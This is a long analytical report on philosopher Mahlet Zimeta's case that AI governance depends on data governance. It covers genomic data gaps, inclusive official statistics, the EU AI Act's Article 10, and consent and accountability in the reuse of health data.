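# Mahlet Zimeta on data governance as the foundation of AI governance

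## Who Mahlet Zimeta is and what the argument claims

Mahlet Zimeta, who also goes by Milly, is an Ethiopian-British philosopher and writer who works on data and technology policy in the United Kingdom. In her writing on artificial intelligence (AI), she starts with the data that AI systems learn from and asks who appears in it, who is missing, and who profits from collecting it. These questions support her general argument about regulation, that governments and companies cannot steer AI well while they neglect the data it depends on.

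The argument in that general form is a reconstruction. Zimeta (2023) came closest to stating it in *Why AI must be decolonized to fulfill its true potential*, a short article for the magazine of the think tank Chatham House. She uses "decolonizing AI" to mean undoing colonial patterns of exclusion, extraction and control in the technology, and preventing new ones. The article does not use the phrase "data governance". Some of the argument's missing steps appear in papers from organisations that employed her, and readers have to supply at least one themselves.

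### From philosophy to data policy

According to *Dr Mahlet Zimeta*, a profile on the website of Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy (CSaP), Zimeta studied philosophy, politics and economics at Oxford, followed by an MPhil in philosophy at Cambridge and a PhD in philosophy at York. She has worked for two funders of British health research, and she managed research partnerships in health and finance at the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI. In both fields, the useful data is personal and was usually collected for another purpose.

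Zimeta next led the policy programme on data and digital disruption at the Royal Society, the UK's academy of sciences. Its projects covered data governance, data science skills and privacy-enhancing technologies, which let analysts work on data without exposing the people in it. She was therefore working on data governance, under that name, at least three years before the Chatham House article. The article doesn't use the term, probably more because the magazine has a general readership than because she doubted the idea.

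From September 2020 to November 2022, Zimeta was Head of Public Policy at the Open Data Institute (ODI), a non-profit that promotes open and trustworthy use of data. On the ODI's *Dr Mahlet (Milly) Zimeta* page, her former colleagues credit her with leading its work on the UK's National Data Strategy, data protection reform, inclusive data and the secondary use of health data in Europe. Secondary use means using data for a purpose other than the one it was collected for, such as using patient records for research.

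By September 2023 she was freelance. She later became Head of AI, Data & Digital Identity at techUK, the British technology industry's trade association, where her team's work covered AI adoption, AI safety and digital ethics. CSaP still lists her in that job, but this is out of date. Her latest recorded post is Head of Digital & Data Policy at Which?, the UK consumer organisation, whose *Dr Mahlet ("Milly") Zimeta* page gives that title and lists four policy submissions dated between 8 September 2025 and 1 April 2026. She therefore seems to have left techUK by September 2025.

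Zimeta has worked for a trade body representing technology companies and for Which?, a group representing their customers. A paper she helped to produce at either place shows what her employer was willing to publish, which may be more or less than she believes.

### Data questions and model questions

In this report, data governance means the rules, roles and institutions that determine how people collect, check, share and use data, and who is accountable for it. AI governance means the laws, standards and practices that guide how people build, test, release and use AI systems. Training data is the examples from which an AI model learns patterns. Generative AI means models, such as those behind chatbots, that are trained on very large datasets and produce text, images or other content.

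Suppose a hospital wants software that warns staff when a patient is about to get worse. Developers take ten years of patient records, each with test results, blood pressure readings and a note of what happened next. A program adjusts its internal numbers until its predictions match the recorded outcomes as closely as possible. The hospital then runs the finished model on new patients.

Many of the questions this raises are about data. The patients gave their details to get treatment, so who may permit this other use? Do the records come from every clinic or only from those with modern computers? Did night staff fill in the forms as carefully as day staff? If a diagnosis code is wrong, whose job is it to correct it?

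Other questions are about the model: how many false alarms the ward will accept, who tests the software before its first use and after each update, whether a doctor may overrule it, and who compensates a patient whose decline it missed. A hospital could have flawless records without having answered any of these questions.

Some questions involve both data governance and AI governance. If a regulator orders the hospital to show that the warnings are equally reliable for every ethnic group, that is AI governance, but the hospital can comply only if staff recorded patients' ethnicity correctly. How widely the case for data governance applies depends a good deal on how many AI rules are like this one.

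### The texts and how much each can prove

The Chatham House article is the strongest evidence because Zimeta signed it alone, had no employer's position to represent at the time, and wrote entirely about AI. Its weakness is that it takes only about four minutes to read and moves from genetics to government statistics to working conditions without explaining how they connect. The word "governance" appears once, in the full name of environmental, social and governance (ESG) reporting, in which companies publish their record in those areas.

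The ODI material is far larger and harder to attribute. A 2021 version of her Open Data Institute profile lists thirty items, including blog posts, reports, consultation responses and project pages. Only one is credited to her alone: a post of 15 April 2021 on the report of the Commission on Race and Ethnic Disparities, which the British government had set up. That post is good evidence of her own thinking about data and race, but it isn't about AI. Nearly all the rest credit her alongside colleagues, sometimes six or seven of them, without giving anyone's role. These shared items include a response to the European Data Governance Act, a fellow's report with Janis Wong on data governance for online learning, and essays that approach data policy through the science fiction of Isaac Asimov and Octavia Butler. It is fair to treat them as a record of what the ODI argued while Zimeta led its policy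 team, but attributing any particular sentence to her would be a mistake.

Talks fall in between. In October 2021, for example, the ODI advertised a public conversation on "big questions for big tech" with Zimeta and Susannah Storey, a senior civil servant. A speaker's words are her own, but Zimeta was appearing as an ODI official, and people are less careful in conversation than in print.

The Which? submissions are the most recent texts and deal with AI directly, but they too are institutional. *The impact of AI adoption for telecoms customers* (Lowe and Zimeta, 2026) is a bylined summary of a response to Ofcom, the communications regulator. Zimeta is the only named contact on a response to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology about AI trials, which ties her to that document a little more closely but doesn't make it her own work. A further submission, on "smart data" schemes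 that let consumers pass their data from one firm to another (Which?, 2025), has her name in its file name. It says that firms with little good data about consumers offer products that fit people badly, which is a version of the concern about thin data that doesn't involve AI.

Zimeta also writes journalism under the byline M.G. Zimeta. The London Review of Books, on its *M.G. Zimeta* page, introduces her as a philosopher and writer. Her pieces go back to August 2011, when she wrote about the American prosecution of the activist Aaron Swartz over the mass downloading of academic articles. Her latest piece in the London Review of Books, from January 2025, opens in a Tokyo restaurant where small robots use OpenAI's technology to chat with diners, passably enough until somebody asks a robot about itself. These pieces show a long interest in who controls information and in how machines behave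 among people, but they provide very little evidence for a thesis about regulation.

### The argument in four steps

Put in order, the reasoning runs as follows.

1. AI models learn from data, so the quantity and quality of the data affect how well they work. *Stated by Zimeta.*
2. Faults in the data pass into the models. *Stated for missing and unrepresentative data; inferred for other faults.*
3. Once a model has learned from faulty data, people can repair it only in part. *Inferred.*
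4. Therefore anyone who wants to govern AI has to govern its data. *Inferred.*

Step 1 closely follows Zimeta's own statement that "the quantity and quality of relevant data affects the accuracy and usefulness" of any model. Hardly anyone would dispute it, since machine learning is learning from examples. Which? (2026), in the full response to Ofcom, uses the Turing Institute's definition of machine learning as algorithms that "can 'learn' by finding patterns in sample data". The claim is also modest, since it leaves open whether data matters more than the model's design or computing power.

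A numerical example shows the mechanism behind step 2. If 95 of every 100 records in the hospital's archive come from one group of patients and 5 from another, then in a program that minimises its average error over all the records, a percentage point of error in the large group counts as much as 19 points in the small one. The program will adopt a pattern that is noticeably less accurate for the small group in return for a slight gain on the large one, because its average error falls. This can happen without anyone intending it. Zimeta's own example is genomic research, which has concentrated so heavily on people of white European ancestry that models built on it "may not be effective" for most of humanity. She is describing a risk that follows from unrepresentative data, and has not measured how any particular model fails.

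Data can also be faulty because labels are wrong or because a company took it from people who never agreed to hand it over. The article says little about how such faults affect a model, so extending step 2 to cover them is an inference. Which? (2026) has since partly made that extension in a response to the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), with Zimeta as one of two contacts. It warned that an AI system can create new data about a person and so replicate a privacy harm in every system it feeds. The response also identifies a kind of data gap that the 2023 article does not consider. People who refuse online tracking, a choice that good data governance is supposed to protect, leave thin records, and a financial firm's software may treat them worse as a result.

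Step 3 has the least support in Zimeta's writing. Her account of decolonization includes easing old harms as well as preventing their return, which if anything assumes that some repair is possible. She comes closest to the premise when she remarks that faster drug discovery is "dwarfed by data gaps that limit what research can be done". This could reasonably be read to mean that adjusting a model cannot recover information nobody collected, but Zimeta does not say so explicitly.

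Better evidence for step 3 comes from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). Stan (2026), in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*, reported on 8 October that ten AI developers had changed their data practices. According to Heaton (2026), in *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?*, the regulator accepts that removing a person's details from a model already trained on them is still an unsolved problem. Heaton writes for an advisory firm and was summarising press coverage, so this is a second-hand account of the ICO's position. It also covers only personal data. Whether developers can correct a biased or harmful model after training is a separate question, and the answer is contested for generative AI.

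Which? adds a practical reason to act early. The ICO is slow to deal with complaints, and the longer it takes, the further an AI system can spread the harm before anyone steps in. Repairing problems late therefore allows more harm, but this doesn't show that late repair fails.

The first three steps are about causes and the fourth is about rules, so moving from step 3 to step 4 requires assuming that governing AI includes preventing its serious faults, and that developers will not fix their data unless someone holds them accountable for it. Zimeta would probably accept both assumptions. She blames extractive business models for much of what is wrong with AI and complains that the digital economy has no equivalent of ESG reporting. But with the reporting complaint she is asking for accountability for companies' conduct in general, and data is only one part of that.

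### A weaker and a stronger claim

If the four steps hold, they support the weaker of two claims, that governing AI well requires governing its data well. Safety testing, liability law and human oversight could each be just as necessary without contradicting this claim.

The stronger claim is that data governance must come first and that other AI rules depend on it. The word "foundation" suggests this reading, since builders lay a foundation first and it supports the rest of the building. But the claim needs premises beyond the four steps. Its defender would have to show that most of the important AI rules are like the order to test the hospital's software on every ethnic group, which nobody can carry out without good records. By contrast, the hospital could adopt a rule letting doctors overrule the software even if its records were bad, and bad records might give it more reason to do so.

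Nothing in Zimeta's signed article commits her to the stronger claim, and parts of the article fit it poorly. She objects to the environmental impact of large models and to the use of AI for coercive surveillance. More complete data would not reduce that impact, and it could make the surveillance more effective.

The Which? papers support the same reading, though they are institutional texts and should be treated with caution. In December 2025 Which? responded to a government plan for an "AI Growth Lab", a supervised trial in which regulators would relax particular rules for companies testing AI products. Ministers had proposed keeping some protections in force throughout, including human rights, consumer rights and workers' protections. Which? (2025) asked them to add data protection, privacy rights and protections against discrimination. It thus treated data rules as essential but did not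 rank them above the other protections. Three months later, Which? told the FCA that the current minimum requirements for businesses using AI come from both data protection law and consumer protection law.

The response to Ofcom that same month focuses more on governing models, and its requests would apply even if a company's training data were flawless. Which? wanted telecoms companies to tell customers when they are dealing with a language model, show them how to reach a person, and design chatbots that vulnerable people can use.

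## Data gaps and the limits they set on AI

Zimeta's main example of a data gap, meaning missing or thin data about a group, place or subject, comes from genetics. AI is good at finding patterns in large datasets, such as collections of human genomes. Researchers look for genetic variants, or differences in DNA between people, that tend to occur alongside a disease or protect against it. But according to Zimeta, 86% of the world's genomic research uses the genes of people with white European ancestry, who make up roughly 12% of humanity. Besides the risk that models will work poorly for everyone else, she warns that variants found only in neglected populations stay undiscovered, including some that could lead to medicines for people of any ancestry.

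On her figures, the favoured group makes up 12% of the population but has an 86% share of research, which is roughly 45 times as much research per head as everyone else (86/12 divided by 14/88). The article puts the rest of the world at "nearly eight billion people", though 88% of eight billion is about seven billion.

### What the 86% counts

The 86% figure comes from *Diversity in Genomic Studies*, a Nature Medicine paper by Fatumo, Chikowore and colleagues (2022). They took it from the GWAS Catalog, a public register of genome-wide association studies, as it stood in mid-2021. In these studies, researchers compare the DNA of many people and record which variants are more common in those with a given trait. The figure is the share of samples in these studies that come from people of European descent. It isn't a share of research projects, and it leaves out the many genomic studies that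 aren't in the Catalog. It also isn't quite a share of people, because researchers reuse samples. Geneticists rely heavily on collections that are easy to access, such as UK Biobank, whose participants are mostly of European descent. Pomales-Matos, Lyerly and colleagues (2026), in *Ancestry gaps in cardiovascular GWAS*, warn that their own similar count may include the same person several times.

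The 12% figure comes from somewhere else. The medical magazine Proto (2022) put people of European ancestry at 16% of the world's population, which would lower the ratio from 45 to about 32. Zimeta's criticism holds with either figure, and the gap is wider for some groups. South Asians are about a sixth of humanity but supplied 0.8% of the samples, so if Europeans are 12% of the world, Europeans have about 150 times as many samples per head as South Asians. People of African ancestry supplied 1.1%, and most of them were African Americans. More than 90% of Africa's ethnolinguistic groups have no representative genetic data.

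Whether representation has improved since then depends on whether one counts participants or studies. Pomales-Matos and colleagues put the European share of participants at 90.53% in mid-2025, while *Bridging Ancestry-Stratified Bias in Pharmacogenomics AI* puts it at 87–88% for the same period. But *The Human Pleiotropic Map of GWAS Associations and Therapeutic Implications* reports that the share of studies with more than a tenth of their participants from non-European backgrounds rose from 23.2% before 2017 to 35.1% by the end of 2024. Both can be true if more studies recruit widely while the largest still recruit mainly Europeans.

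### How far accuracy falls

Saunders, Vrieze and Liu (2026), in *Insights into the Cross-Population Transferability of Polygenic Scores for Substance Use*, measured the loss of accuracy in one common kind of genetic prediction. A polygenic score adds up the small effects of many variants:

score for person *i* = Σ (effect of variant *j* × number of copies of *j* that person *i* carries)

The researchers took the effects from earlier association studies, the largest of which covered almost 2.7 million people of European ancestry. They tested the scores for five smoking and drinking traits on 217,812 participants in All of Us, an American health research programme. They measured accuracy as the share of variation between people that a score explained beyond age, sex and broad ancestry. The table shows how much accuracy the European-trained scores kept on average, with their accuracy in Europeans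 set at 100%.

| Ancestry of people tested | Number of people | Accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|
| European | 124,338 | 100% |
| American (a genetic category that includes many Latin Americans) | 39,491 | 36.0% |
| East Asian (two traits only) | 5,367 | 22.5% |
| African | 48,616 | 3.8% |

Much of the loss comes from how association studies work. They usually find a marker, a variant that people tend to inherit together with the one that has the effect. In a population with a different history, the two may be inherited together less often, so the marker predicts less accurately. The studies also most easily detect variants that are common among their own participants. Both problems would arise even if the underlying biology were the same everywhere, so they are good evidence for step 2 of the argument, that faults in the data pass into the models.

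The 3.8% is among the worse results, though. In *Dissecting the Predictive Accuracy of Polygenic Indexes for Behavioral Phenotypes*, Alemu, Young and colleagues (2025) tested about fifty traits and found that scores kept roughly a quarter of their accuracy in people of African ancestry. Scores for blood measurements kept more of their accuracy than scores for education. The smoking and drinking scores were also weak to begin with, since the best of them explained only 11% of the variation even among Europeans.

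Limited data already affects patients. Pomales-Matos and colleagues cite a study of genetic testing for cardiomyopathy, a disease of the heart muscle, in which 39.8% of patients from under-represented minorities got an inconclusive result, compared with 24.6% of White patients.

Evidence also supports Zimeta's point about undiscovered variants. Some people of African ancestry have low cholesterol because they carry variants that disable the PCSK9 gene, and Fatumo and colleagues say that discovery led to a class of cholesterol drugs. Saunders and colleagues found that a genetic score for drinking built from about 161,000 East Asian participants worked far better in East Asians than any other drinking score did in any group, including one built from 2.4 million Europeans. The main reason was a single variant that affects how the body handles alcohol and is common in East Asian ancestries but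 extremely rare elsewhere.

### Where a better model helps

Some genomic models are largely free of the problem. *Ancestry-specific performance of variant effect predictors in clinical variant classification* (Hoffing, Zeiberg and colleagues, 2026) examines AI tools that estimate whether a rare change in a gene is harmful. It uses data from 425,978 UK Biobank participants and databases of variants already classed as harmful or harmless. When all the variants were pooled, the tools appeared to perform differently for Europeans in almost every comparison. But the European data contained more of the rarest variants, which are easier to classify. Among variants of similar rarity, only 5 of 42 comparisons showed a significant difference.

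The likely reason is that these tools rely mostly on evolutionary evidence. If a stretch of DNA has stayed the same across many species, a change to it is probably harmful, whoever carries it. Hoffing and colleagues acknowledge that rarity is harder to estimate for the smaller populations, so they may have missed some differences. Still, step 2 needs to be qualified, because a skewed dataset damages a model only to the extent that the model depends on something that differs between the people included and the people left out.

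Better methods can also narrow an existing gap. In *Bridging ancestry gaps in genomic risk prediction with tabular foundation models*, Das and Cui (2026) tested a general-purpose model that predicts from a table of solved examples without retraining. It lost less accuracy in under-sampled groups than conventional models, but performed poorly where a genetic variant's effect changed with ancestry. After they trained it further on 190 artificial tasks containing such changes, its predictions became steadier for people genetically distant from the examples.

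This bears on step 3, the premise that later repair is only ever partial. Here the repair was substantial, and it came from artificial data. But Das and Cui had used association studies of six ancestry groups to choose which variants to include, so the repair also depended partly on existing data about the under-sampled groups. *Transformer models in genomics* is more pessimistic about transformers, the type of neural network behind chatbots. It claims that later training on more diverse examples does not remove a European skew learned at the start. It supports this with a study of polygenic scores, a much simpler kind of model, so the claim about transformers is still mostly an inference.

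### Who is missing from official statistics

Zimeta extends the argument from genomic data to national statistics. She writes that these under-represent some communities, which undermines AI in public services, including education, justice, housing and transport. She gives no figures and names no country or community, so the detail has to come from her British work of two years earlier.

In March 2021 Zimeta opened a discussion on inclusive data, meaning data that covers everyone in a society and describes them properly. The published account of the ODI's *Inclusive data roundtable* (2021) argues that because good data makes AI possible, major national datasets such as official statistics need to represent the society they describe. One question from the event distinguishes between data that nobody collects, data that is collected and then rejected, and data that its holder won't share. The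 distinction is useful because adding a question to a survey doesn't help when a department already has the data but won't release it.

Later that month the ODI answered a consultation by the UK Statistics Authority, in a response credited to Zimeta and her colleague Alan Walker. The ODI called for a systematic search for data gaps and for consistent ways of recording protected characteristics, the traits such as race, sex and disability on which equality law forbids discrimination. It also wanted data collectors to specify which characteristic they were measuring and why.

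Small groups are hard to measure even in a well-run survey. Suppose a government surveys 10,000 people and one community makes up 0.2% of the population. A proportional sample will include 20 of its members. If ten of them report bad housing, the estimate is 50%, give or take about 22 percentage points, which is too imprecise for planning services or training a model. For a reliable estimate, statisticians would have to recruit many more members of that community than a proportional sample would include.

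In *The weird and the wonderful*, her 2021 post on the race disparities report, Zimeta describes her own experience of a version of this problem. She had reported racist harassment at work, and an independent investigation ended in a warning for the harasser. Later she began to doubt that the organisation had kept a record, but privacy rules that exist for good reasons prevented her from finding out. A freedom of information request would not have helped, because she was the only ethnic minority person there and any precise figure would have identified her. A request for her own data would have come back redacted, because it was also data about the harasser.

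The post discusses AI only briefly, but that discussion strengthens step 2. The disparities report had named historic data as the main source of bias in automated systems, and Zimeta took up the point, writing of "haunted algorithms". A model trained on records of discriminatory decisions can still learn to discriminate even if the records are complete and accurate. She also criticised the report for ignoring what AI could do to reduce disparities. As an example, she cited the British Film Institute, which had used computational techniques to assign a gender to 250,000 credited film contributors and so trace women's careers. Software filled a data gap there, which poses a problem for the stronger claim that data governance must come first.

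Official progress since then has been slow. The Inclusive Data Taskforce, for which the consultation gathered evidence, made its final recommendations in 2021, according to the UK Statistics Authority's *Annex* to its evaluation of the taskforce. Five years later, the ONS (2026), Britain's national statistics office, reported that officials were still reviewing the standard ethnicity categories and asking whether forms need more tick-boxes. The Authority did recommend in June 2025 that England and Wales hold a compulsory census in 2031. A census tries to count everybody, so statisticians can use it to check who is missing from other datasets.

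### The colonial explanation

Zimeta blames both gaps on European colonization, which she says "erased" communities. Fatumo and colleagues partly support her explanation for genomics. They attribute the dominance of European and American scientists to better technology, infrastructure and funding, and link some of those advantages to past and present exploitation. They add that past abusive research has left many communities distrustful.

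They also list more mundane causes. Researchers have left out people of non-European descent because mixed ancestry complicates the statistics, many funders support only institutions in their own country, and poorer governments have more urgent things to pay for. The European share of samples rose from 81% in 2016 to 86% in 2021, and empire alone can't explain a rise that recent. Zimeta offers no evidence of what causes the gaps in national statistics.

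The four-step argument doesn't depend on history. A model trained mainly on Europeans will do worse for other people whether their data is missing because of conquest or convenience. History matters more for the remedy, because if people stay away after researchers exploited them, a larger recruitment budget won't bring them back. The Tiwi people of northern Australia have taken part in kidney disease research for more than thirty years, and an agreement signed by their land council gives them control over the research priorities and samples. History also matters for Zimeta's moral claim about who should put things right, which is separate from whether the models work.

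### Why better data may not be enough

In *Recalibrating assumptions on AI*, which Chatham House published five months before Zimeta's article, Holland Michel (2023) argues that governments are wrong to treat more data as a requirement for better AI. Zimeta's case might seem to rest on that assumption. Records from one hospital may be a poor fit for patients elsewhere, and a dataset that matches the population today will become outdated. Even a representative dataset can produce a harmful system, as when developers train a chatbot on unmoderated internet forums.

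Zimeta can accept most of this, since she asks for relevant and representative data and never simply for more data. *KidneyGenAfrica multi-cohort Genome-wide association study and polygenic prediction of kidney function* provides a little evidence for her view. In one African cohort, scores built from Southern African data predicted kidney function better than scores built from data pooled across many ancestries. But the Southern African scores explained only 0.11% of the variation and the pooled scores 0.007%, so neither would be useful to a doctor.

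A study by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, recounted in *Applications of artificial intelligence in personalized nutrition interventions*, is a harder case for Zimeta's thesis. A commercial algorithm helped decide which of millions of American patients got extra care, and at the same risk score Black patients were considerably sicker than White ones. The developers had used spending on healthcare as a stand-in for health. Adding more Black patients' records would have repeated the mistake on a larger scale. A defender could save the thesis by counting the decision about what a column of data stands for as data governance, but that stretches the term to cover what most developers would call model design.

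The other worry is that filling a data gap exposes the people who were missing from the data. Holland Michel points out that turning facts about people into machine-readable data always creates a privacy risk, and that a later government can abandon the safeguards under which an earlier one collected the data. Microsoft withdrew a public set of millions of photographs of about 100,000 people after it emerged that makers of surveillance technology had used it. The ODI roundtable had raised the same concern, asking when it might be better to be invisible. For someone whose immigration status or sexuality puts them at risk, staying out of a database may be a sensible choice.

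This objection applies to collecting everything, which Zimeta doesn't propose. In her 2021 post, she says policy should balance transparency against privacy, and data governance can include a decision to leave some data uncollected. But people who stay out of the data will probably still get worse predictions, like those who refuse online tracking. People who enter it gain little power unless they also get some control over its use, which is a matter of consent and accountability.

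### A legal duty, now postponed

The European Union wrote part of this reasoning into law in Article 10 of its AI Act, adopted in 2024. The article, titled "Data and data governance", applies to high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applicants or decide who gets public benefits. Developers must use training, validation and testing data that is relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the system's intended purpose. They must take account of the place and setting in which people will use the system. They must also check for harmful biases, identify any data gaps that would prevent compliance, and find ways to address those gaps. As adopted, the article let developers process sensitive data such as ethnicity, under strict safeguards, where they needed it to detect and correct bias.

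Article 10 requires developers to match their data to their users, but it doesn't require anyone to collect what is missing. A company selling a high-risk genetic test, for example, would have to show that its data suited the intended patients. It could do this by recruiting a wider range of people, or much more cheaply by declaring the test suitable only for people of European ancestry. The Act also exempts systems that developers build solely for scientific research, which would cover many of the drug-discovery models in Zimeta's example. It deals with risk management, human oversight and accuracy in separate articles, which fits the weaker claim better than the stronger one.

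High-risk systems were due to come under these rules in August 2026, or a year later for AI built into products that already need safety approval. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). Until those dates, a developer who trains a high-risk system on unrepresentative data may break equality or data protection law but will not breach Article 10.

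## Access, consent and accountability for data

A developer may be unable to obtain a representative set of records, and the people in it may not want the developer to have it. Access covers who can obtain data, for which purposes and on what conditions. Consent is a person's agreement to a particular use of data about them. Accountability means that an identifiable person or organisation has to explain how they used data and faces consequences for misusing it.

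Data governance has to provide for access, consent and accountability, although strengthening one can weaken another. At the ODI, Zimeta helped produce a good deal of work on access, and in 2023 she complained about a lack of accountability, but she says very little about consent in the writing she signed alone.

### Access to health records

The Open Data Institute (ODI) published its main study of access to health data in September 2021. *Secondary use of health data in Europe* (Boyd, Zimeta and colleagues, 2021) compared the policies of the EU and 29 countries, including the UK. The report names Mark Boyd as lead author, though the ODI's announcement lists Zimeta first. The drug company Roche commissioned the study. According to the ODI, Roche wanted to understand and contribute to European policy on health data. The ODI calls the report independent, though one recommendation, that governments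 bring drug companies into health data networks, plainly suited Roche.

The team divided policy into 22 components, such as disease registries, privacy regulation and patient participation, and scored each for the quality of the policy and progress in carrying it out. Fifteen countries, including the UK, were in the leading group. But thirteen of the components concern infrastructure and only two concern ethics, so a country could score zero on ethics and still get 91% of the available points. The researchers acknowledge this imbalance and warn that they scored what governments had adopted without judging how well it worked. In some countries, the policy documents described a robust network of registries that nobody was maintaining.

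They found that disagreement over the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which Britain kept in amended form after Brexit, was one of the biggest obstacles. In 2021 German law let scientists reuse health data but excluded private industry. Strict readings of the GDPR in the Netherlands had limited the use of health data for AI, while Lithuania had set up isolated environments where developers could use health data to build AI tools. The OECD's *Facilitating the secondary use of health data for public interest purposes* calls the growing fragmentation of the rules a structural impediment. The EU has since adopted a regulation for a European Health Data Space, which aims to address the fragmentation, according to *Secondary use under the European Health Data Space* (2025).

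Boyd and colleagues found that governments rarely considered using health data to reduce health inequalities. This bears on Zimeta's concern with missing groups, because opening up access doesn't ensure that anyone will use the data for the people whom medicine has neglected.

### British plans for public data

Access also depends on data infrastructure, meaning datasets and the standards, technology and organisations that keep them usable. British governments have tried to build it several times. *Mapping data in the UK government*, a 2021 ODI report by Freeguard, lists a promise of common standards in 2000 and a National Information Infrastructure that ran from 2010 to 2015. In 2017 ministers promised a national set of registers, or authoritative lists, by 2020. Officials ended that work in 2021 without success.

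The current attempt is the National Data Library, which Labour promised in its 2024 election manifesto as a way to bring research programmes together and help public services use data. In July 2026 the UK Government was still gathering evidence that might inform the library. Its public call for views, *Data regulation in the age of AI and other data‑intensive technologies* (2026), covers personal and non-personal data but not copyright, and closed on 9 September.

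Ministers want Britain to adopt AI faster than any other G7 country, and they wrote that this depends on "how well data is accessed, shared, governed and reused". That is close to the weaker claim, that AI cannot be governed well unless its data is, but ministers were talking about adopting AI, not controlling it. They reported that 83% of firms handle data but only 15% share or sell it. Companies had told ministers they were unsure when they could lawfully use personal data on a large scale, how far they could reuse it for new purposes, and who was responsible when several firms handled it in turn.

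The UK Government did not answer these questions in the call, but asked whether the rules needed more guidance, targeted changes or "more fundamental reform". It was therefore promoting AI across the economy while still reviewing its basic data rules. A defender of the stronger claim, that data governance must come first, would argue that it should have settled those rules before promoting AI.

### Who should agree to the reuse of patient records

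Zimeta does not mention consent in her 2023 article. She comes closest in her foreword to another ODI report, Stiglich and Davies's *Experimentalism and the Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2022). There she recalls filling in a LinkedIn profile to apply for a job at an education company, at a time when she owned neither a laptop nor a smartphone. The site's algorithm then began recommending jobs at Google. She presents this as technology opening up her life, and does not object to LinkedIn using her data for something she had not come for. One anecdote is not enough for a theory of consent, so the comparison below relies on the ODI's work and on the law.

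A hospital that wants to train warning software on ten years of patient records needs each patient's readings in order, along with what happened to that patient. Totals and averages would not be enough, although Boyd and colleagues define secondary use as the use of aggregated data. A record that detailed may identify someone even without a name, so the hospital needs some authority to use it.

The hospital could ask every patient for consent. This respects people's choices, but some patients will have died or moved away, and those who agree may differ from those who don't, which can make the data less representative. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that 95% of the records come from one group and 5% from another. If 80% of the large group agrees but only 40% of the small group does, the small group's share falls to 2.6%. A percentage point of error in the large group then counts as much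 as 38 points in the small one, up from 19. Consent also protects people less than it seems to. Patients may withdraw it under the GDPR, but that doesn't make the earlier use unlawful, and the hospital may be unable to remove their details from a model it has already trained.

The hospital could instead rely on a law that permits the reuse without consent. The Israel Tech Policy Institute's *Using Health Data for Research* (2021) quotes the GDPR's rule that research shall "not be considered to be incompatible with the initial purposes" of collection, provided that safeguards are in place. The hospital would still need a lawful basis for using health data and would have to show that it was doing research. A published study by its own scientists would probably qualify. A company training a product to sell is a harder case, although commercial research can count under Britain's Data (Use and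 Access) Act 2025.

This route keeps the dataset nearly complete, but patients have no say. If they learn about it from a newspaper, some may start withholding information from their doctors. Lawmakers can give patients some say by letting them opt out, as the EU did in the European Health Data Space. If, hypothetically, 3% of the large group and 10% of the small group opted out, the small group's share would fall only from 5% to 4.7%. People generally keep the default, so an opt-out usually loses far fewer records than a request for permission.

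Both routes deal with patients one at a time, but some harms affect whole groups. Suppose the software predicts that people from a certain housing estate will recover badly, and a manager uses its scores to ration beds. A resident who refused to share her records would lose out along with her neighbours. Stiglich and Davies report that experts at the ODI's roundtables saw this weakness in data protection based on individual rights and wanted rules that recognise the collective aspects of data.

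A panel of patients with the power to refuse could block the use of the scores to ration beds. But someone has to choose the panel, and its members may not be typical of the people they speak for. Adjoa Anyimadu, who worked on the ODI project, says in the same report that experts from diaspora communities, whom organisers might treat as voices of a marginalised group, often came from elite networks in their home countries. A panel can also approve something that a minority of patients strongly opposes.

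The most workable option for the hospital looks like a combination of a law that permits research in a secure setting, a patient panel that can refuse particular uses, and an opt-out for individuals. This would lose some data and take longer. Boyd and colleagues recommend one part of this, an ethics committee that includes patients, but they found few places where patients had any role in governing the reuse of their data. Even in Finland, which they admired, they found it hard to see how patients could take part across all the schemes.

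### Taking part without having power

Zimeta's interest in collective participation is better documented than any view she holds on consent. In September 2021 she opened a roundtable on marginalised communities in Europe and North America, part of a series that the Open Data Institute (ODI) named after science fiction writers. The ODI's *Le Guin's data identities* lists the questions from her talk, including how such communities have improved data practice for everyone else. At a second event that December, according to the ODI, she asked how policymakers could get past a "deficit model" that defines these communities by what they lack.

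This is a useful correction to her own argument about data gaps, which treats the same communities mainly as missing from the data. David Warrell, another member of the project team, says he learned from Aaron Franks of Canada's First Nations Information Governance Centre that disenfranchised groups are often over-represented in datasets built by watching them against their will. Adding more data about them would not help. Stiglich and Davies make the general point that "representation in data does not equal power or control".

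The same test applies to the groups Zimeta praises in 2023. She names researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, who were looking for ways to make Western norms less central. She also names communities at MozFest, the Mozilla Foundation's festival, that were developing alternatives to existing voice and facial recognition technology, and the Indigenous Protocol and AI Working Group, which explores how Indigenous ideas about knowledge and existence could shape AI. She values these groups for widening the range of perspectives, but a company can listen to a perspective and ignore it. She doesn't say that any of the groups can stop a project.

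Other communities have claimed that kind of authority. First Nations governments in British Columbia aim to assert sovereignty over data about their people through a data governance initiative. The Tiwi people's agreement on kidney research goes further than anything Zimeta describes in the article, and it would support her argument better than her own examples.

### Who answers for data in the British government

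In August 2021 the ODI invited the public to help list every organisation and initiative in the UK government with a significant role in data. Freeguard was the lead author of the resulting report, and Zimeta was on the project team. Contributors found well over 100 bodies. Over 65 were departments or other official organisations, over 30 were advisory boards, networks or communities, and about a dozen were professional groupings spanning several departments.

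The confusion contributors found is more revealing than the total. They pieced some entries together from job adverts and obscure minutes. The Government Digital Service's governance page still cited a ministerial group that had left no public trace since a 2015 press release. Freeguard remarks that "if everyone is responsible, nobody is responsible". He also found that fairness had less institutional support than most other areas, a year after an algorithm for awarding A-level grades had discriminated against some schools and pupils.

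The list shows who had a formal role, but not who would answer for a mistake. It is also out of date, because in 2023 ministers moved most data policy to a new Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and NHS England absorbed NHS Digital. But the problem it exposed also applies to AI. If the hospital's software misses a dying patient because of a wrongly coded diagnosis, the hospital can blame the supplier, the supplier can blame the records, and several public bodies have some interest in each. Data protection law assigns duties according to who decides how and why to use personal data. In its 2026 call, the UK Government asked whether this way of assigning duties still suits long AI supply chains.

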